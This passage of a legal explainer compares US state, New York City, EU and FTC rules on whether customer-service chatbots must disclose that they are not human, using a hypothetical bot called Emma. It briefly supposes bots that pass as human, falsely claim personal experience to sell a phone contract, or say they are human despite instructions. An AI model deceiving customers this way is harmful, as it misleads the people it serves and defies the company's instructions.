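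The requirement that the deception be about content excludes many cases. Suppose the retailer whose bot, Teddy, bought used clothes from customers had admitted choosing a human name so that people would think a person was there. The chats led to sales, but the retailer didn't lie about the deal, because the cash offers were real. A prosecutor could argue that "Hi I'm Teddy" is itself deceptive content, but the law would hardly need to mention content separately if any pretence of being human counted as deception about it.

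Emma is even further from what SB 1001 prohibits, since a customer who wants her bill corrected isn't buying anything. The law would cover a bot that recommended an expensive phone contract by claiming to have the same one at home and love it, because the bot's false identity would support a false claim that helps sell the contract.

Intent is also hard to prove, since outsiders seldom know why a company chose a particular name or picture.

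### Belief: California's law of 2026

California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to "large private businesses", meaning those with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It defines a customer as a person whose account address is in California, and a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and handles service or support for the sale or delivery of goods or services.

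The law bars a large business from representing that its chatbot is a human. The business must also disclose clearly and conspicuously that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" if a reasonable person interacting with it is likely to be misled into believing it is human. The disclosure has to appear in the medium the chatbot uses, so a notice in the website's terms and conditions would not be enough for a bot in a chat window. The words "virtual assistant" in small type would probably fail too, because small type is not conspicuous and the words do not make clear whether the assistant is human.

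According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the reasonable-person rule in the June version of the bill required disclosure if a reasonable person "would be misled". The final version says "is likely to be misled", which should be somewhat easier to prove. California's law on companion chatbots, which are built for continuing social relationships, still uses "would be misled".

Neither version specifies how many customers must make the mistake. In the pizza experiment, 27% of the people who saw no label thought the scripted bot Sara was human. That is too few if "likely" means that a typical customer would probably be misled. But in *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), an advertising case, a California appeal court interpreted "likely to deceive" to mean that a significant portion of reasonable consumers could probably be misled. If a court read AB 1609 the same way, a prosecutor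 could make a reasonable case with 27%.

Sara might still fall outside the law, because AB 1609 defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An LLM-based bot clearly does this, but a bot that matches keywords to prewritten replies arguably doesn't.

The rule also concerns a person "interacting with" the chatbot, so a court would presumably consider the messages as well as the picture. A bot with a logo and no human name might need a label because it writes like a person. Clumsy messages might make it obvious that the customer is talking to a bot, even if it has a photograph.

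### Does a name "represent" that a bot is human?

AB 1609 bans representing a bot as human, but it doesn't mention names or photographs. A company breaks the ban if its bot tells a customer "I'm a real person", whether or not the customer believes it. It is less clear whether the greeting "Hi, I'm Emma" next to a photograph also breaks the ban. No court has yet interpreted the law, so what follows is inference from its text.

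The best argument for reading the ban narrowly is that if any misleading name and picture counted as representing the bot as human, there would be little need for a separate disclosure rule for bots that mislead people without claiming to be human. The ban also has no exception for labelled bots, so if a human name and face always counted as a claim to be human, even "Emma, an AI assistant" would be illegal. That would be hard to reconcile with a law that lets companies deal with misleading bots by labelling them.

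On the other hand, people can imply a claim without stating it. A picture of a woman in a headset beside the words "Customer Care Specialist" looks like an introduction to an employee. The law defines a "customer service agent" as a natural person, so a company that gave its bot that exact title would be using the legal term for a human.

A sensible compromise is to judge the presentation as a whole. "Emma, an AI assistant" would then not be a false representation. Emma with a job title, a photograph and no AI label might break both rules. The choice between readings makes little practical difference to most companies, because a clear label would probably satisfy either one.

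### Penalties, exemptions and the right to a person

Only a public prosecutor can enforce AB 1609. The law expressly creates no private right of action, so a customer who feels deceived by a bot can't sue under it. The customer may still be able to use other laws, because AB 1609 adds to existing duties without replacing them.

The maximum penalty is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If an unlabelled bot counted as one violation, the company would pay at most $5,000, a trivial sum for a business of this size. If every misleading chat counted, a thousand chats could cost it up to $9,995,000.

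The law also requires large businesses, during business hours, to make a good-faith effort to connect customers with a human agent within 15 minutes of their request, or to give them an appointment within one business day. A business acts in good faith if it follows reasonable commercial standards designed to achieve compliance. This leniency applies only to the duties about human support, so it doesn't excuse a missing label.

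The right to ask for a person depends on the bot being labelled, because a customer who believes that a bot called Emma is an employee has no reason to ask. If the bot refuses a refund, the customer may conclude that the company's staff reviewed the case and rejected it.

Emma has so far been a phone company's bot, and AB 1609 exempts services that a business provides under, and in compliance with, the state utility regulator's telecommunications rules. The exemption covers the whole law, including the rules about identity, so an unlabelled Emma might be legal at some phone companies but illegal at a large clothing retailer. The law also exempts consumer reporting agencies and hospitals' communications about care and billing.

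### Must the customer ask first?

Maine and Utah also have disclosure laws, and neither has a revenue threshold like California's. Maine's 2025 law forbids using a chatbot in trade with consumers in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human being, unless the business clearly and conspicuously tells her she is not. "May mislead" sounds even easier to prove than California's "likely to be misled". A small hotel in Maine could break the law by using a bot named Emma without disclosing that it is a bot, while AB 1609 would not cover a hotel of similar size in California.

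Utah passed its law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025. In an ordinary consumer transaction, a business that uses generative AI has to disclose the AI only if the customer clearly asks whether she is dealing with a human or an AI. People in regulated occupations, such as health care, have a stronger duty to disclose in high-risk interactions. A business that discloses the AI at the start and throughout the interaction is protected from enforcement of these duties.

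Utah's approach prevents the worst answers when a customer sincerely asks whether a bot is human, but it doesn't help customers who never think to ask. A joking "are you even human?" may also not be clear enough to trigger the duty to disclose.

A broader California bill, AB 410 of 2025, would have required bots to disclose their identity before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked, and barred them from misrepresenting themselves as human, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill did not get past the Senate Appropriations Committee.

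### Europe: disclosure unless it is obvious

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 starts from the opposite presumption to AB 1609. Article 50(1) requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people are informed they are dealing with an AI system. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty.

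The two laws differ most when customers are unsure. If 60% of customers realise that a bot called Billio is a bot, 10% think it is a person and 30% don't know, a company could argue that it needs no label in California because a reasonable person isn't likely to be misled. In Europe, it would have more trouble arguing that Billio was obviously a bot. These are inferences from the laws' wording, and regulators or courts may set different thresholds.

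The exception looks weak for Emma. A human name, a photograph and a job title make it less obvious that she is a program, so a company that chooses them undermines its best argument for leaving out the label. Most customers now expect bots, as the company could point out, but knowing that a bot may be answering doesn't make it obvious that this particular agent is one.

Article 50 requires clear information no later than the first interaction. A label in the greeting can satisfy this, even though few people who saw Sara's label remembered it afterwards. Repeating the label beside every message would be safer for customers, but the article doesn't expressly require it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small businesses.

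The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the system's provider, which may be a different company from the one whose customers use it. If a shop buys a finished bot from a software firm, the firm is normally the provider, although the shop may choose the name and photograph. If the shop has a bot developed and puts it into service under its own name or trademark, the shop is the provider. To be safe, a software firm could build in a label that its clients can't remove.

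The shop also has to obey the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A practice can be misleading even if every statement is true, because the overall presentation counts. To be misleading, it must be likely to deceive the average consumer about something relevant, such as the identity or attributes of the trader or its agent, and likely to cause her to take a "transactional decision" she would not otherwise have taken.

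That term covers more than buying. It includes decisions about whether to exercise a contractual right, so dropping a refund claim because Emma seemed to be an employee with authority could qualify. If Emma just corrects the bill, it is hard to see what the customer would have decided differently. The directive is therefore probably less useful against Emma than the AI Act, which doesn't require any effect on a decision.

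### New York City's proposal

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it used an automated system without making clear from the outset that no human was answering. The department wouldn't have to show that a reasonable person would have been misled.

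The proposal also covers more kinds of technology than AB 1609 does. National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* lists traditional telephone systems and rules-based chatbots alongside AI, so a scripted bot like Sara would need a label. The rule appears to apply to businesses of any size, and it may reach companies outside the city that deal with its residents.

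Most of the proposal concerns what the city calls "doom loops", in which customers go from one useless menu or reply to another. Commissioner Samuel Levine told reporters that companies had used technology to "ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds" (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Businesses would have to let a customer transfer to a person in one step, such as pressing a button. If nobody was available, they would have to explain how else to get human help. A company that advertised customer service but repeatedly gave irrelevant or wrong answers would also break the rule.

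The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones within two years of an earlier penalty, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). Companies might also have to compensate customers. Infobae says the rule would not cover businesses under federal jurisdiction, including airlines and national banks, but National Law Review treats it as an open question whether banks would be covered.

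Companies would have to keep records for three years, including logs of every covered interaction and the disclosures made at the start, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). These records would make a missing disclosure much easier to prove than a company's intent. It is less clear whether the logs would have to include the bot's picture and job title, which an investigator would need to judge the whole presentation.

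The city would also stop companies from blaming their technology for a violation. If Emma told a customer she was human, despite instructions not to, the company couldn't avoid responsibility by saying the model made it up. AB 1609 has no such clause, although a prosecutor could argue that a bot's representations are the business's own.

The rule was still a proposal in late November 2026, when WilmerHale's legal alert appeared on The Legal 500, a website about law firms. National Law Review gives 19 November as the date of the public hearing and the deadline for comments, but The Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both. The proposal specifies no effective date.

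The city already has a general ban on deceptive practices. The Legal 500 reports that, in a policy statement of 1 October, the department said it applies its consumer protection law to "representations made by chatbots". A company that names its bot Emma and doesn't label it as a bot could therefore be breaking the law even before the new rule is final.

### The net impression

The United States has no general federal law requiring support bots to identify themselves. In 2025, two senators proposed requiring contact-centre agents to disclose immediately where they were or whether they were AI, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee says federal efforts have been unsuccessful so far.

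The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can still act against deceptive practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct. Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers can be enough.

The agency and the courts look at the "net impression", which is what the words, pictures and layout convey together. A literally true statement can leave a false impression, and accurate small print doesn't necessarily correct it. This approach suits Emma's case because her name, photograph and title together suggest that she is an employee without saying so. A clear label could change that impression, while "virtual assistant" at the bottom of the window might not.

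Whether the impression is material depends on the situation. In the telephone experiment by Luo and colleagues, telling people that the caller was a bot reduced purchases by almost 80%. That would give the FTC very strong evidence that the caller's identity affected what those people did. There is no comparable evidence for customers who want a bill corrected.

In a survey quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. This suggests that many customers care who is answering, but it is weaker evidence. A company ran the survey, its chief published the results in a business magazine, and people may be less patient in a real queue than in a questionnaire.

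The FTC has acted against false human identities in a more extreme case. In 2016, the operators of the dating website Ashley Madison agreed to pay $1.6 million to settle charges by the agency and several states, including that they lured men into paid membership with fake profiles of women and had poor data security. The men were paying for the chance to meet the women in the profiles, so the fact that those women didn't exist mattered to the purchase. A customer who contacts a bot about a billing problem isn't paying to meet anyone, so the case would be a poor precedent for a complaint about the bot's human name or face.

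### Could Emma be a "synthetic performer"?

Rules about artificial people in advertisements may apply to some chat avatars. A New York State law signed in December 2025 requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", a digitally created figure intended to give the impression of a human performer who isn't recognisable as any real one. California's SB 1050 also concerns synthetic performers in advertising.

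Such a rule would probably not cover a stock photograph used for Emma, since it shows a real model. An AI-generated portrait comes closer, but a small, still picture beside a message is hardly a performance, and a chat about a bill is not normally an advertisement. The case for applying the rule would be stronger if a moving, talking Emma greeted visitors on a shop's home page and recommended products. How far SB 1050 could apply to a chat avatar would also depend on how it defines a performer and an advertisement.

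Rules on synthetic performers deal with whether the person in the picture exists, but a support customer needs to know who is writing the messages. It would therefore be odd to require a disclosure for a generated face but not for an equally realistic stock photograph.

### Applying the rules to Emma

Suppose that Emma is now the customer-service bot of a clothing retailer with annual revenue of $2 billion and customers in all these places. The retailer commissioned the bot and runs it under the retailer's own name. The chat window shows a stock photograph and the title "Customer Care Specialist", but no label saying that Emma is a bot. An LLM writes every message. It corrects an overcharge on a customer's bill and would say that it is an AI if asked. The results in the table are inferences from the rules, not rulings.

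| Rule | What matters most | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Intent to deceive about identity and content, for a sale or a vote | No violation |
| California, AB 1609 | Whether a reasonable person is likely to be misled | Probably a violation from January 2027 |
| Maine | Whether a reasonable consumer may be misled | Probably a violation |
| Utah | Whether the customer clearly asks | No violation |
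| EU, AI Act | Whether it is obvious that Emma is an AI | Probably a violation |
| EU, unfair practices | Whether the mistake affects a decision | Uncertain, and doubtful for a simple correction |
| FTC | The net impression and whether it is material | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| New York City, proposed | Whether the company tells customers at the start | A violation, if the city adopts the rule |

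The retailer could probably fix nearly all of these problems by changing the greeting to "Hi, I'm Emma, an AI assistant" in clear, normal-sized type. It could then keep the name, and most likely the photograph too. The job title would be harder to defend, because it still describes an employee, and a customer who missed the greeting might rely on it.

If Emma tried to sell the customer a coat after correcting the bill, the FTC's rules and the EU directive would become more relevant, because mistaking Emma for a person could affect whether the customer bought it. SB 1001 would probably still not apply as long as Emma described the coat truthfully.

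### Objections and enforcement

Businesses have objected strongly to the new rules, mostly to the parts about human support. Opponents of AB 1609 included the California Bankers Association, the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet. InternetWorks, another industry group, argued that a business offering an AI chatbot to even a few users could have to provide human support for all users, which would be expensive. It also warned that time limits would push agents to hurry instead of solving problems. These comments concerned an earlier version of the bill, and the legislature later relaxed some of its terms.

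The complaints in New York are similar. Infobae reports that Steven Fulop, head of the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem. According to National Law Review, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts that human agents will help much if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. He also warns that the cost of complying may raise prices.

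These are serious objections to a right to reach a person, but they don't apply to a label. Adding "an AI assistant" to a greeting costs almost nothing, and an inspector can see at once whether it is there. A more relevant objection is that labels may put customers off, as they did in the telephone experiments. But a company that made this argument to a regulator would be conceding that the information affects what customers do, which makes it "material" under the FTC's definition.

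AB 1609 takes effect in January 2027, and its enforcement will then depend on how much time public prosecutors choose to spend on it. New York City might go further. Its mayor has proposed a separate law, the POWER Act, that would let individuals and some non-profit organisations sue over deceptive and other unlawful practices. According to National Law Review, the proposed statutory penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, and breaches of the chatbot rule could support such claims. If both measures pass in that form, a customer who mistook Emma for an employee might be able to sue without waiting for a public official to act.
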